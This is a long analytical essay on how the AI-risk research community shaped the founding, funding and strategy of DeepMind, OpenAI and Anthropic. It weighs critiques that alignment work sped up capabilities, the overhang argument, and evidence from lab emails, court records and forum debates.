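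In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, from 2021, Yudkowsky said that his despair came mainly from technical problems rather than problems of coordination. He thought that even if the social situation were vastly better, a handful of cooperating projects could not stop somebody else from building AGI and killing everyone between three months and two years later. On that view, even a lab that followed all of the field's advice would not have saved anyone, so his pessimism does not prove that the labs ignored the field.

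### From researchers to governments

MIRI's view of the labs also shows in its next change of strategy, which its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024) dates to 2023. Until then, MIRI had mostly done alignment research and talked to technical people who might do such research themselves. It then made an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI its first priority. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) says the strategy changed because MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop frontier development. The public had reacted to Yudkowsky's warnings in early 2023 more sensibly than MIRI expected.

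In its *2024 Communications Strategy*, MIRI (2024) says it most wants to reach policymakers, the advisers they trust and the general public, along with some deeply technical readers who can check its arguments. It does not list lab managers, although it does ask labs and governments to prepare an "off-switch" in case they later decide to shut development down. MIRI also refuses to soften its message to get a hearing. It says many people at more diplomatic organisations agree with it in private but tell the public a watered-down version. If that is true, those people were keeping their access to powerful institutions by staying quiet about what they believed.

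MIRI had given up on the labs more clearly than any other organisation, but one of its staff, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed with the new priorities. MIRI printed her dissent in a footnote. She thought research remained the institute's greater advantage in the medium to long term. She also expected more from influencing decision-makers at the labs and building a scientific consensus about the risks than from hoping for substantial regulation in the next one to three years.

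### How far the warnings spread among the staff

If only the leaders of a lab take a danger seriously, an adviser has few allies when those leaders change their minds. *The inordinately slow spread of good AGI conversations in ML* (Bensinger, 2022) argues that most people in machine learning had never had a serious conversation about AGI. Researchers who came to worry about it seldom told their colleagues. They feared sounding strange or seeming to attack their own field, and few scientists are used to holding back research because of what it might do decades later. Bensinger thought high salaries were only a small part of the problem, since researchers could talk about AGI much more than they did without coming close to resigning.

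This explanation is more hopeful for the field than the commercial one, because starting conversations is easier than removing investors' demands. Still, a former researcher at a big technology company's AI lab confirmed in the comments that such conversations were difficult to start. Colleagues there treated any mention of AGI safety, even over lunch, as bad manners, because it distracted from the work, implied that the work was harmful, and marked the speaker as "one of those LessWrong people". That team wasn't building anything like AGI, so the story may not apply to OpenAI or DeepMind. Another commenter's explanation was less flattering to the field. He found the existing arguments about AI risk unconvincing and suspected that effective altruists widely accepted them because the discussion mostly drew people who already believed them. If he is right, some researchers at the labs may have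 heard the case and reasonably rejected it.

The discussion under Bensinger's post then turned to OpenAI. Kerry Vaughan, a critic of companies that build AGI, had assumed that OpenAI's staff widely discussed worries about catastrophe, since these had played a part in its founding. He asked on Twitter whether he was wrong, and Michael Page replied that, in short, he was. One reader wondered how that could be, when the founders of all three labs were among the first people to take AI risk seriously. The reader suggested that perhaps OpenAI could not have hired enough top researchers if it had insisted that they share the founders' concern.

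Another commenter thought that concern about risk was only part of the founders' motivation, and that Musk was afraid of what Hassabis might do with AGI, while Altman wanted to do interesting things with AI in any case. The commenter believed that Altman and others at OpenAI had since come to understand the risks much better, but thought this was very different from choosing staff because they understood the risks.

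One defender of OpenAI asked why people on LessWrong so often said that it gave existential risk a low priority. The defender said that OpenAI had employed some excellent safety researchers, published several pieces of safety work since 2020, and limited its investors' profits when it could have become an ordinary company, but admitted that the departure of many safety researchers was a bad sign. A critic elsewhere in the thread pointed to OpenAI's statement of the risks of DALL-E 2, its image generator, which focused on stereotypes such as showing flight attendants as women. This is weak evidence of what the company cared about most, since a document about an image generator would naturally discuss the faults of its images.

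These commenters disagreed about OpenAI's priorities but described much the same company, with leaders who knew the arguments, a group of able safety researchers, and a staff that had mostly joined for other reasons. Advisers in such a company can get the chief executive to listen, but they can't count on much support from everybody else.

### Decisions that would count against this view

Sceptics can make their position too easy to defend by saying, after each concession, that the lab gave up little, so they need to say in advance what would count as a significant sacrifice. A good counterexample would be a lab that gave up something its managers wanted, such as revenue or several months' lead over a rival, because people from the field asked it to. The lab would also need to have had no other good reason to do so, such as bad publicity, government pressure or a product that wasn't ready.

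Public agreement does not meet this standard. In 2023 the chief executives of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI took the statement as a sign of how much opinion had changed. Signing it was remarkable, but it did not commit any of them to delay or cancel a model. A responsible scaling policy would be better evidence once it had stopped a lab from releasing a model the lab badly wanted to sell.

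Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model in 2022 is the closest thing to a counterexample. Advisers did not prevail over managers in this case, because Anthropic's managers already shared the field's fears. But the field had helped to form those managers' views, which counts as influence even though nobody overruled them. If Anthropic's account of its reasons is accurate, sceptics have to limit their claim to labs whose leaders still needed persuading, or argue that Anthropic would make fewer such choices as it needed more capital.

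Altman's dismissal was the clearest test at OpenAI of the sceptics' claim that investors and employees decide conflicts with the board. If the directors had kept him out against the wishes of Microsoft and most of the staff, they would have disproved that claim, whatever their reasons for dismissing him.

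## The case that the influence was large and did harm

Unlike the sceptics, other critics think AI-risk researchers changed the labs a great deal and made matters worse. Some, mostly people inside the field, say its members sped up the race they feared. They usually believe the danger the field warns of is real. Others, mostly academics who study what AI does to people now, say talk of extinction drew attention and policy away from existing harms. Many of them doubt that extinction is a serious prospect.

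### Warnings from inside the field

The blogger Scott Alexander (2015) raised an early version of the first charge in *Should AI Be Open?*, days after OpenAI announced its founding. OpenAI's founders hoped to prevent any one company from controlling powerful AI by sharing their research. Alexander thought this might work if AI improved slowly and was easy to control. But if control was hard, he thought the best hope was for a careful developer to get well ahead and use the extra time to work on safety. A lab that published everything would let its least careful rivals catch up.

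OpenAI soon moved away from full openness, so the danger did not take quite the form Alexander described. But he had seen that people could start a lab because they took the risk seriously and still make the risk worse.

Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, believed by 2023 that something like this had happened. In the comment on the labs' founding that Marginal Revolution quoted, he called the field's effect on the arrival of powerful AI "quite large".

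### How the line between alignment and capabilities wore away

*What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how this could have happened. Richard Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, so he is criticising former colleagues and often himself. He argues that alignment researchers did much to advance the most capable AI systems, and that the term "alignment research" lost most of its meaning as a result.

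Ngo's argument starts from a rule that many in the field accepted, that researchers should do work that advances alignment more than it advances capabilities. To apply the rule, a researcher has to guess what would have happened without her work. She can choose from many possible futures, so if she already wants to do a project, she can usually find one in which it helps. He thinks the rule had little influence at first, and hardly guided MIRI at all. It became much more important as effective altruists brought in their habit of justifying work by its expected consequences.

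In a reply to a reader, Ngo sketched how training the largest model in the world could come to count as a contribution to alignment. Someone works directly on a hard part of alignment. A colleague develops a training method because it might help with that work later, and a third person trains a much larger model because the method works better on larger models. Each step has a plausible link to the one before. In Ngo's simplified history, MIRI and the young Paul Christiano worked on the hard part, Christiano then worked on RLHF at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei argued for larger language models partly because alignment research needed them.

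Ngo also attacks the defence, which Karnofsky shares, that somebody else would have done the same work. Ngo points out that when OpenAI released ChatGPT, the people most likely to do that work instead were alignment researchers at the other two labs, who were using the same excuse. Each lab might have been right that holding back alone would achieve little, but the delay could have been much longer if all three had held back together. The defence is therefore stronger for a single engineer deciding whether to take a job than for a movement whose members had friends at every leading lab.

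Anthropic's founders are especially exposed to this criticism, since several of them helped scale up OpenAI's language models before they left. Ngo argues that Amodei, by racing for OpenAI early on, did a lot to create the problem he now says he is solving by racing for Anthropic. Harsher critics say the founders lost the world so much time that nothing Anthropic did afterwards could make up for it. That conclusion depends on a large estimate of the lost time. The journalist Karen Hao supports such an estimate in *Empire of AI*, arguing in a passage Ngo quotes that only OpenAI could have started the race to build enormous models. Ngo disagrees, because computing was becoming cheaper for everybody.

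### Why few people objected

Bad arguments do less damage when other people attack them. Ngo says this rarely happened, because people in the field were afraid to criticise powerful people in public and treated assuming good faith as a virtue. He uses "pragmatic alignment" to mean accepting arguments from consequences while almost never calling out their misuse.

Some of Ngo's evidence is personal. The few public criticisms of the field's closeness to the labs before ChatGPT included Hoffman's post on the OpenAI board seat and a later post by Adam Shimi. When Ngo reread Shimi's post, he found he had strongly downvoted it, and he thinks he did so because he feared the field would alienate OpenAI.

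Ngo also looked for public criticism of OpenAI that Christiano had written while working there, and found only an endorsement of its safety team. He admits that he and most of the other alignment researchers at OpenAI did no better, and says he singles out Christiano as the most influential of them. By Ngo's account, Christiano had argued inside the company against scaling up language models for the sake of alignment research. Outsiders could not know this, so many took his presence as a reason to trust OpenAI's strategy. If that is right, Christiano's reputation helped OpenAI win trust even though he lost the argument inside the company, so both the sceptics and these critics can cite the case.

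Former employees had a further reason to keep quiet. In the discussion of his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), Christiano confirmed that he had signed the company's standard exit agreement, which barred signatories from disparaging the company. He also confirmed that he had not publicly disclosed signing it before, and he disputed a reader's interpretation of the terms. However, the agreement can't explain what he left unsaid while he was still employed.

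Restraint also brought few rewards. Jan Kulveit, a member of a Prague research group that studies the alignment of complex systems, recalled in a comment on Ngo's essay that in early 2023 the group had discussed several ways to get more out of language models, such as giving them space to write out their working. The group thought these ideas would mainly advance capabilities, so it published none of them and went on with theory. He said it got almost no credit and had trouble raising money and keeping people. He suspected that if the group had pursued the ideas, it would have grown and its members would have become richer and better known.

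Ngo thinks that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals, a pattern he calls "pessimization", should not be trusted with great power, and neither should a community that lets them carry on. He is not confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because judging that would require the kind of large-scale forecast he doesn't trust himself to make.

Much of Ngo's evidence is memory and inference, and he has had to correct some of it. He accused Amodei of being unwilling to hold back a paper on how models improve with size. He withdrew the claim after one reader pointed out that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months and another said they had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it.

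### The overhang argument

Of the arguments Ngo thinks the field misused, the most important is that faster progress now prevents an overhang, and so prevents a sudden jump in capabilities later.

Some invented figures show how this could work. Suppose the largest training run that the world's chips allow is 1 unit today and doubles every year, reaching 64 units in year 6 and 1,024 in year 10. Suppose models become useful for studying the dangers at 64 units and become dangerous at 1,024. If labs always train the largest model they can, researchers get four years with the useful models. If labs stay at 1 unit until year 9 and then use every chip available, they jump to 512 units, and researchers get one year. The dangerous model arrives in year 10 in both cases, so the only effect of restraint is that researchers lose three years of study.

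The example assumes that the supply of chips grows at the same rate whatever the labs do. Suppose instead that impressive early models attract so much money that the largest possible run quadruples every year. The largest run then reaches 64 units in year 3 and 1,024 in year 5. Researchers get two years with the useful models, which is still better than one, but the dangerous model arrives five years sooner. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much more they can learn from advanced models than from weaker ones and from theory.

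Christiano made the argument about several kinds of progress. In passages that Ngo quotes, he said that underinvesting in AI agents built on language models would create "dry tinder", because investors would rush in later and make the easy improvements all at once. He also thought that avoiding RLHF would lead people to underestimate AI systems for longer, which would slow progress at first and make it more abrupt afterwards. He preferred that training a transformative model cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, since developers who already spend heavily have less room to increase spending suddenly.

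Ngo objects that people applied this reasoning to every input they wanted to speed up. A researcher who improves algorithms can say that a shortage of chips will hold back progress later, and someone who encourages investment can say the same about a shortage of ideas. Each argument holds only if some other input stays scarce. If people in the field find reasons to speed up algorithms, investment, public understanding and getting more out of existing models, little is left to slow progress. Ngo adds that safety advocates in Washington have worked to get more AI researchers into the United States, and that some people in AI governance have considered starting a European AI project.

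Chips were the most likely lasting bottleneck, because factories take years to build. But Ngo notes that AI investment accounted for 39% of real growth in the American economy in the first nine months of 2025, so success with early models probably did bring more chips. He also observes that many safety researchers now take seriously the possibility that AI will rapidly improve its own software without needing more chips. If they are right, he says, work meant to use up spare hardware has brought that rapid improvement closer.

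Altman used the argument too. Ngo remembers him saying in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would help to reduce a possible overhang of computing power. When Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add computing power, he concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives, though Altman may simply have changed his mind. In either case, Altman had a safety argument for what OpenAI already wanted to do, and Ngo says that he and others there were far too willing to accept it.

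One of the argument's defenders replied that it was about how fast systems improve once they are already very capable, when governments and researchers can learn the most from them, and not about delaying dangerous AI. On this view the argument holds even if AI starts to improve its own software, because a smaller stock of chips would still slow that improvement. Another reader answered that investment in chips will probably be growing fastest at about the time AI begins to improve itself, which would mean the earlier acceleration came at close to the worst possible time. A third, who had once found the argument extremely convincing, now thought that if the boom in language models had started four years later, it would not have moved much faster.

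The overhang argument is valid when something outside the labs' control limits progress. For the years up to 2023, people who made the argument needed to show that their own success would not attract money that loosened that limit. The later boom in investment makes this hard to believe.

### Replies from Christiano and others

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended the RLHF work he did between 2017 and 2020 and stood by his reasons for it. He also wrote that RLHF research is not automatically good for the world, and that people should reject the vague idea that progress in RLHF is progress in alignment. So he publicly drew the distinction that Ngo says the field had lost, though about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

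One commenter on Christiano's post thought the team that built ChatGPT would probably have developed RLHF, or something equally good, without him. Other readers argued about how much investment ChatGPT had brought in. One thought $10 billion was not a crazy figure, and a guess in the same discussion put total AI investment in 2023 at between $200 billion and $500 billion. On those figures, ChatGPT would account for 2% to 5% of a year's investment. These figures are guesses, and they leave out the larger sums invested later.

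Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on supervising AI systems, gave the most careful reply to Ngo. He accepted that many kinds of alignment work had made AI more commercially valuable and so sped up investment. He thought this was nearly unavoidable because many of the faults customers notice are alignment failures, so a method that makes a model do what its developers intend will usually also make it a better product. Marks also argued that trying RLHF first made scientific sense, because researchers can't tell whether a more complicated method adds anything until they have tested the simple one.

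He then asked critics to count the benefits. Current models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't. They write out much of their reasoning in words people can read, and they are somewhat useful for tasks whose results can't be checked automatically, including some safety work. Marks thought the field's research had contributed to all this, and said he would rethink his career if someone showed that such research had made things worse overall. But he called the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect". Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but put most of them down to luck. Marks has a stake in the answer, because his own job is among those in question.

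Some readers disputed what "pessimization" should be measured against. One argued that a group brings about the opposite of its aims only if it leaves things worse than if it had done nothing. This reader thought the field had succeeded by that standard, since alignment was further along at today's level of capability than it would otherwise have been. Another reader agreed, but thought the field had plausibly done worse than it would have under an obvious alternative, such as refusing all capabilities work. The first reader replied that nobody accuses effective altruists of harming animals because some of them chose to work on other causes. *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure* makes a similar argument about activist movements, attributing most of the cases that Ngo counts as pessimization to ordinary mistakes.

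The strength of the critics' case again depends on the choice of counterfactual. If the field had never existed, the labs might have moved more slowly, but there would have been hardly any alignment research either. The case is much stronger when the comparison is with a field that existed but stayed away from capabilities work.

A defender of the people at the labs doubted that even that alternative would have been better. The defender argued that Google, Facebook and Nvidia would have continued without them, and that the leaders of the most advanced labs would then have had no record of speaking about extinction. People who wanted governments to act would have come to politicians as complete outsiders, with the companies campaigning against them. This reply explains well why people listened to the warnings of 2023. The defender said less about whether the extra time would have been useful,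 and simply doubted that anyone would have used it well.

Ngo softened his view on whether the harm was foreseeable. A reader told him that Yudkowsky, a critic of the labs' methods, had praised an early paper on RLHF. Another corrected this, saying that Yudkowsky had liked a follow-up study because it measured how far RLHF could be pushed before it broke down. Ngo said this moved him somewhat towards seeing the work as a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight. His charge of self-deception is therefore weaker against the early RLHF researchers than against people who kept using the same justifications after ChatGPT's success.

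### The charge that attention was diverted

In *The TESCREAL bundle*, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres (2024) make the broader argument that the people who fear AGI and the people who build it share an ideology, and that both treat AGI as a goal that hardly needs defending. Gebru is a computer scientist who lost her job at Google after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, and Torres is a philosopher. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, a set of overlapping movements that mostly share a hope of using technology to transform humanity. Gebru and Torres trace these ideas back to the twentieth-century eugenics movement.

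Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this history. They argue that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, so researchers should build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test because they know what each system is supposed to do. They also say that companies use talk of safety and of benefiting humanity to avoid responsibility for harm to marginalised groups and for the concentration of power.

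Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the AI safety community in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They examined its online forums and careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They found that recruitment and research reinforced each other, and that members had spread into companies, universities and policy organisations, where they could keep shaping the debate. This helps to explain how a small group gained an audience. But a study of this kind doesn't establish whether the field diverted attention from existing harms, which would require comparing the attention those harms received with what they would have received without the field.

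Cowen made a different complaint about policy in his post on Marginal Revolution, where he called the "Doomsters" the greatest accelerationists in practice. He argued that voters and officials associate threats to the nation's survival with the national security establishment, so more talk of doom will give that establishment more power over AI. He doubted that the field would like the result and suggested that it might do better to focus on ordinary legal problems such as copyright and libel. This was a prediction, and he offered no evidence that it had come true.

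People in the field usually reply that concern about one kind of harm need not reduce concern about another, and that testing models before release can serve both. They also reject the argument from ancestry, since an idea's origins don't settle whether it is true, and the movements in the acronym disagree about a great deal. But the criticism has some support within the field. A former DeepMind employee wrote under Ngo's essay that the field needed to abandon favourable beliefs about eugenics and "its milder cousin meritocracy". Another reader asked in apparent disbelief whether the writer really equated the two.

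Two accounts in the same discussion count against the simplest version of the charge, that labs promoted talk of extinction to distract the public. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, who started there in 2018, recalled that the company told researchers to dismiss questions about existential risk as science-fiction alarmism and to talk about health and climate instead. It took months of internal argument to change this. Ngo complains that early work at Anthropic on making models "harmless" dealt largely with issues like gender bias and offensive language. That work put some of the labs' safety effort into present-day harms, though it did nothing for authors whose books were used to train the models.

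The testimony about DeepMind is weaker evidence for 2023, when the heads of all three labs signed the statement on extinction. By then politicians had limited time for AI, and people warning of extinction probably competed for it to some extent with critics of AI's existing harms. How much of that time the critics lost is unknown.

The two groups of critics agree about scaling up language models. One of Ngo's readers remarked that AI ethics researchers, unlike many alignment researchers, mostly just disliked AI and had not accidentally advanced its capabilities. Gebru's dispute with Google was partly about whether language models were becoming too large. By then, safety researchers at OpenAI had been helping to make them larger.

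## Whether the labs would have been founded and funded without the field

Critics who blame the field for the AI race usually start with the founding of the labs. People in the field or close to it took part in all three foundings, and emails, court exhibits and company announcements record much of what they did. It is harder to know what the founders would have done without them. The field could have given founders either of the two things they needed, a reason to start a lab and the money to run it.

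### DeepMind

Shane Legg knew the field's ideas years before he co-founded DeepMind. In 2006 he disputed Yudkowsky's plans for "friendly" AI, an early name for aligned AI, arguing on his blog that nobody could prove such a system would stay friendly. In 2008 the Canadian arm of the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, gave him a $10,000 prize for his academic work. But Legg had already worked on AGI at a New York start-up around 2000, so he probably didn't need Yudkowsky to give him the idea of building it.

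The field more clearly helped DeepMind find its first big investor. Peter Thiel paid for the Singularity Institute's yearly conference, the Singularity Summit. The journalist Hal Hodson writes in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to speak there. In August 2010 he gave a talk on what brain science could teach people who wanted to build AGI, but his real goal was to get a minute with Thiel. The journalist Cade Metz writes that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and Legg to Thiel at Thiel's house in San Francisco.

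According to Hodson, Thiel contributed £1.4 million, or 70%, of the £2 million DeepMind raised. Other accounts put his investment at $2.25 million, which is probably the same sum, since the pound was worth about $1.60 in late 2010. Jaan Tallinn has said he was not one of the company's original backers, though short histories often list him as one alongside Thiel. His investment fund took no part in the first round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company, a stake that would have been worth about $6 million at the price Google later paid.

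Thiel's reasons for investing were very different from Yudkowsky's concerns. He had told the 2009 summit that his biggest fear was that the Singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence, would take too long to arrive. The field had brought together founders who wanted to build AGI and an investor who wanted it soon. This counts as influence on DeepMind, even though Thiel did not invest to make the company more careful.

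In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding when AGI was far from respectable, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was in a position to know about OpenAI, but he was also teasing a man who wanted companies like his to stop. The post is therefore better evidence that Yudkowsky had some effect than of how large that effect was.

Hassabis would very likely have started an AI company without Thiel. A former mentor told Hodson that Hassabis had decided by age 20 what he needed to do before he could work on AI at the level he wanted. He then ran a games studio and took a doctorate in neuroscience. But few investors in 2010 would pay for research on AGI, and Hassabis spent a year trying to meet Thiel, so he probably had few other options. With £600,000 instead of £2 million, DeepMind would have hired fewer people and had less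 to show by 2013. A delay of a year or two is plausible, though nobody can say whether another investor would have turned up in the meantime.

By the time DeepMind was for sale, it no longer depended on the field for money. Google bought it for $600 million in January 2014, and Facebook had offered more. Thiel and the other early investors made about 50 times their money. Accounts differ on whether Hassabis had to sell. Hodson says Hassabis had plenty of cash and planned to pay for research by designing games, while others say he was finding it harder to raise enough, with Thiel unwilling to put in more after 2012. Google could afford more than any of the early backers. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, which is 141 times what it raised in its first round.

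### Musk's reasons for backing OpenAI

Elon Musk was also an early investor in DeepMind. He may have helped prompt Google to buy the company by boasting about his investment to Larry Page, a Google co-founder. In early 2014 he tried to buy DeepMind himself and lost to Google.

Musk's worry about AI can't have started with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, though people often say the book turned him against AI. By several accounts, Hassabis had talked to him about the dangers of AI as early as 2012, and Musk had already tried to buy an AI company before the book came out in July 2014. The book did give him a full argument for his worry from an Oxford philosopher. He recommended it on Twitter that August and added that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Within six months he had promised FLI $10 million, and within 18 he had co-founded OpenAI.

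Many of the founders' emails are now public because Musk sued Altman and OpenAI over the company's move towards profit. A jury sided with Altman in 2026, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported. Each side published the messages that helped its case, so the selection may mislead, but the founders wrote them before anyone knew what OpenAI would become.

Altman began his 2015 pitch to Musk with a question from the AI-risk field. In an email quoted by The Verge (2024), he said he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. If not, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". This was an early case of a founder arguing that somebody else would build AI anyway.

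*All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, by the journalist Hayden Field, summarises the plan Altman had by June 2015 for a lab that would create the first general AI, treat safety as "a first-class requirement" and spread the technology widely. Altman suggested five people to govern it: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk agreed to everything. Moskovitz, the man behind the field's largest funder, did not become one of OpenAI's founders, but the list shows that Altman had him in mind six months before OpenAI existed.

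Musk used the field's vocabulary in his messages that year. In November he said that AI was potentially "the biggest near-term existential threat" and that anyone who believed this should act on it. He also suggested naming the lab Freemind, as the opposite of DeepMind, which he accused of wanting one ring to rule them all.

The founders' fear of DeepMind persisted after OpenAI was founded. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) includes a February 2016 email in which Musk wrote that the probability of DeepMind creating a "deep mind" was rising every year and would probably pass 10% within two or three years. In September 2017, two other co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, reminded Musk that all of them feared DeepMind's Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". They raised this because they had begun to fear the same of Musk.

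Yudkowsky and Bostrom had mostly warned that nobody would be able to control a superintelligent machine, but Musk and his colleagues were at least as worried that the wrong person would control it. That fear makes sense only to someone who already believes that AGI is possible fairly soon and would give its first owner enormous power, and few people outside the field were saying so in 2014. Musk and his colleagues therefore probably got this belief from the field, while much of their urgency came from rivalry with Google.

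People in the field disagreed about whether OpenAI's founding was good news. Tegmark, who had raised the $10 million from Musk for FLI, welcomed it in a 2017 book, but Scott Alexander had worried within days of the announcement that it would make a race worse. Musk had doubts too. In April 2016 he asked Nvidia's chief executive for an early supercomputer and described OpenAI as a non-profit trying to develop safe AGI, "hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions".

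Altman might well have started an AI lab without Musk, since he was interested in the technology and ran Y Combinator, a company that funds start-ups. Musk would probably not have joined him without the fear of catastrophe. He already had two demanding companies, and he told Altman he would give up time at both. Without Musk, OpenAI would have lacked its largest early donor and a famous name that helped it recruit.

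### A billion dollars promised, $133 million received

Altman and Brockman first planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them that this would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending, and that they should announce $1 billion. He promised to cover whatever the other donors didn't provide. OpenAI announced at its founding that its funders had committed $1 billion.

Most of that money never came. In *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, OpenAI (2024) said the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) used its tax returns to put the total raised between 2016 and 2020 at about $133.2 million, or 13% of the announced sum.

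In 2023 Musk claimed to have donated $100 million to OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Under oath he put the figure at roughly $38 million in donations and rent, as Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports. Altman testified that Musk had provided 28% of the non-profit's funding, according to California Insider. This nearly matches Musk's sworn figure, since $38 million is 28.5% of $133.2 million.

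Open Philanthropy gave $30 million, or 22.5% of the same total. It and Musk had both publicly called AI a possible catastrophe, and together they gave $68 million, or 51% of all the donations OpenAI received as a non-profit. The share from such donors may be higher. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* lists Alameda Research, the trading firm of Sam Bankman-Fried, among OpenAI's main donors in 2018. Bankman-Fried later became one of effective altruism's largest funders. OpenAI blacked out the breakdown of donations in the public copy of its court filing, so outsiders can't work out the exact figure.

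### What the 2017 grant changed

Open Philanthropy announced its grant in March 2017, shortly before OpenAI's money troubles began. In July Sutskever wrote that the lab had to grow from 600 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, to 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that the chips would cost up to $12 million to buy and another $5 million to $6 million to run over the following year. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year equaled more than half of that total.

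In August Musk held back his usual quarterly payment of $5 million while he negotiated for control of the company. Altman later testified that the lab was then running "on a shoestring" and could soon have run out of cash. In 2018 OpenAI tried to raise $100 million and got just under $50 million. One year of the grant would have been about a fifth of the amount raised. The grant clearly mattered to OpenAI then, and the dispute is about what would have replaced it.

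The most confident answer came from Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation paid for the grant to OpenAI. In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, he put the chance that OpenAI would not have started up without the grant at "effectively 0%", after rereading messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky. The comments can be attributed to him because they appear in his forum profile, where other posts discuss his fortune and the giving decisions he makes with Cari Tuna. He knew more about the grant than almost anyone else, but he also had reason to hope that it had done no harm.

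Moskovitz thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have raised its next round and created its for-profit arm before 2019. He also thought the other early donors might have given more instead. He was quite sceptical that the grant had sped up progress in AI, and hoped that, if anything, it had slowed it.

His 0% is easy to accept, because OpenAI had already been operating for more than a year when Open Philanthropy announced the grant. An anonymous reader replied that critics usually imagine a world in which OpenAI had less money or had to accept worse terms from investors, and so moved more slowly, rather than a world without OpenAI. The reader also wondered why OpenAI would give up a board seat if it could have raised the money on better terms. Moskovitz answered that young companies normally give their main funders a seat and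 don't consider it much of a sacrifice.

Another objector thought that the grant could have mattered by giving OpenAI more chances to get lucky. He compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a model that impresses big investors. The chance of at least one success in *n* draws is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. If OpenAI spent all of its $133 million in donations this way, it would have about a 74% chance of success. Without the grant, it would have $103 million and about a 64% chance. The objector invented the cost and the odds, but his point doesn't depend on them. A lab that might run out of money before its first big success can gain a lot from a modest grant. The gain would almost disappear if OpenAI really had access to the full $1 billion.

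Moskovitz called this a bad analogy. He said OpenAI only had to find $30 million, on whatever terms it could get, to keep going until it had a better model, and did not have to impress somebody with $1 billion to spend. He had been on the board of Vicarious, another research lab without products, and had seen investors fund round after round because they liked the story and saw some smaller successes. He added that, in theory, OpenAI could ask its original donors for the rest of their $1 billion.

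The court records weaken that last argument, because the largest of those donors had stopped paying within months of the grant. The records support the rest of what Moskovitz said fairly well. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and running costs when Musk withheld his money. In January 2018 Brockman reported that the people he was approaching had some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments". The investor Vinod Khosla told Fortune (2026) that he later put in $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion. His investment was larger than Open Philanthropy's whole grant. It was about twice as large as any first investment he had made in 40 years, and he sent his own backers a letter of apology for it. OpenAI could find other money, though it might have had to rely on a few unusually bold people.

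On this evidence, Moskovitz's own guess is the most likely one. The grant probably let OpenAI remain a pure non-profit somewhat longer, perhaps by months. Whether that slowed AI down depends on what OpenAI would have done if it had taken investors' money in 2018. It might have bought more chips and trained large language models earlier, or it might have failed to get good terms and shrunk.

Open Philanthropy may have tried to keep OpenAI a non-profit for longer. In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, an aide to Musk, told him that, according to Altman, Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" and had possibly offered substantially more money if OpenAI stayed a non-profit. This is Altman's account of Karnofsky's view, relayed by Zilis. If it is accurate, this was a rare case in which the field's main funder and a lab's founders wanted different things. Altman said he was happy for OpenAI to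 remain a non-profit, and it did for another year and a half. It then created a for-profit arm because no donor had offered the billions it needed.

One defender of the $30 million grant thought the attention to the money was misplaced. He guessed that people who worked at OpenAI because of concerns about AI risk had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years, and that the grant's effect was tiny by comparison.

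### Anthropic

The field's money mattered most at Anthropic. In May 2021 the company announced a first round of $124 million led by Tallinn. Moskovitz also invested, as did Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. In April 2022 Anthropic announced a second round of $580 million led by Bankman-Fried, who by then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. His companies supplied about $500 million of it. A wiki entry headed *Dustin Moskowitz* lists Tallinn, Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and several effective altruist organisations among the original investors. People from the field led both rounds, which totalled $704 million, though a few of the other investors had no known connection to it.

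Commercial investors would probably have funded some version of Anthropic. Its founders had helped build GPT-3, the most impressive language model of 2020, and similar start-ups found backers. Cohere, a Canadian company started by former Google researchers, raised $40 million in 2021 and $125 million in early 2022 from ordinary venture capital firms. That total is less than a quarter of what Anthropic had raised by the spring of 2022. The comparison is rough, since Anthropic's founders had a stronger record and might have attracted more money than Cohere did. But it suggests that the field's investors made Anthropic several times larger in its first two years than the market would have.

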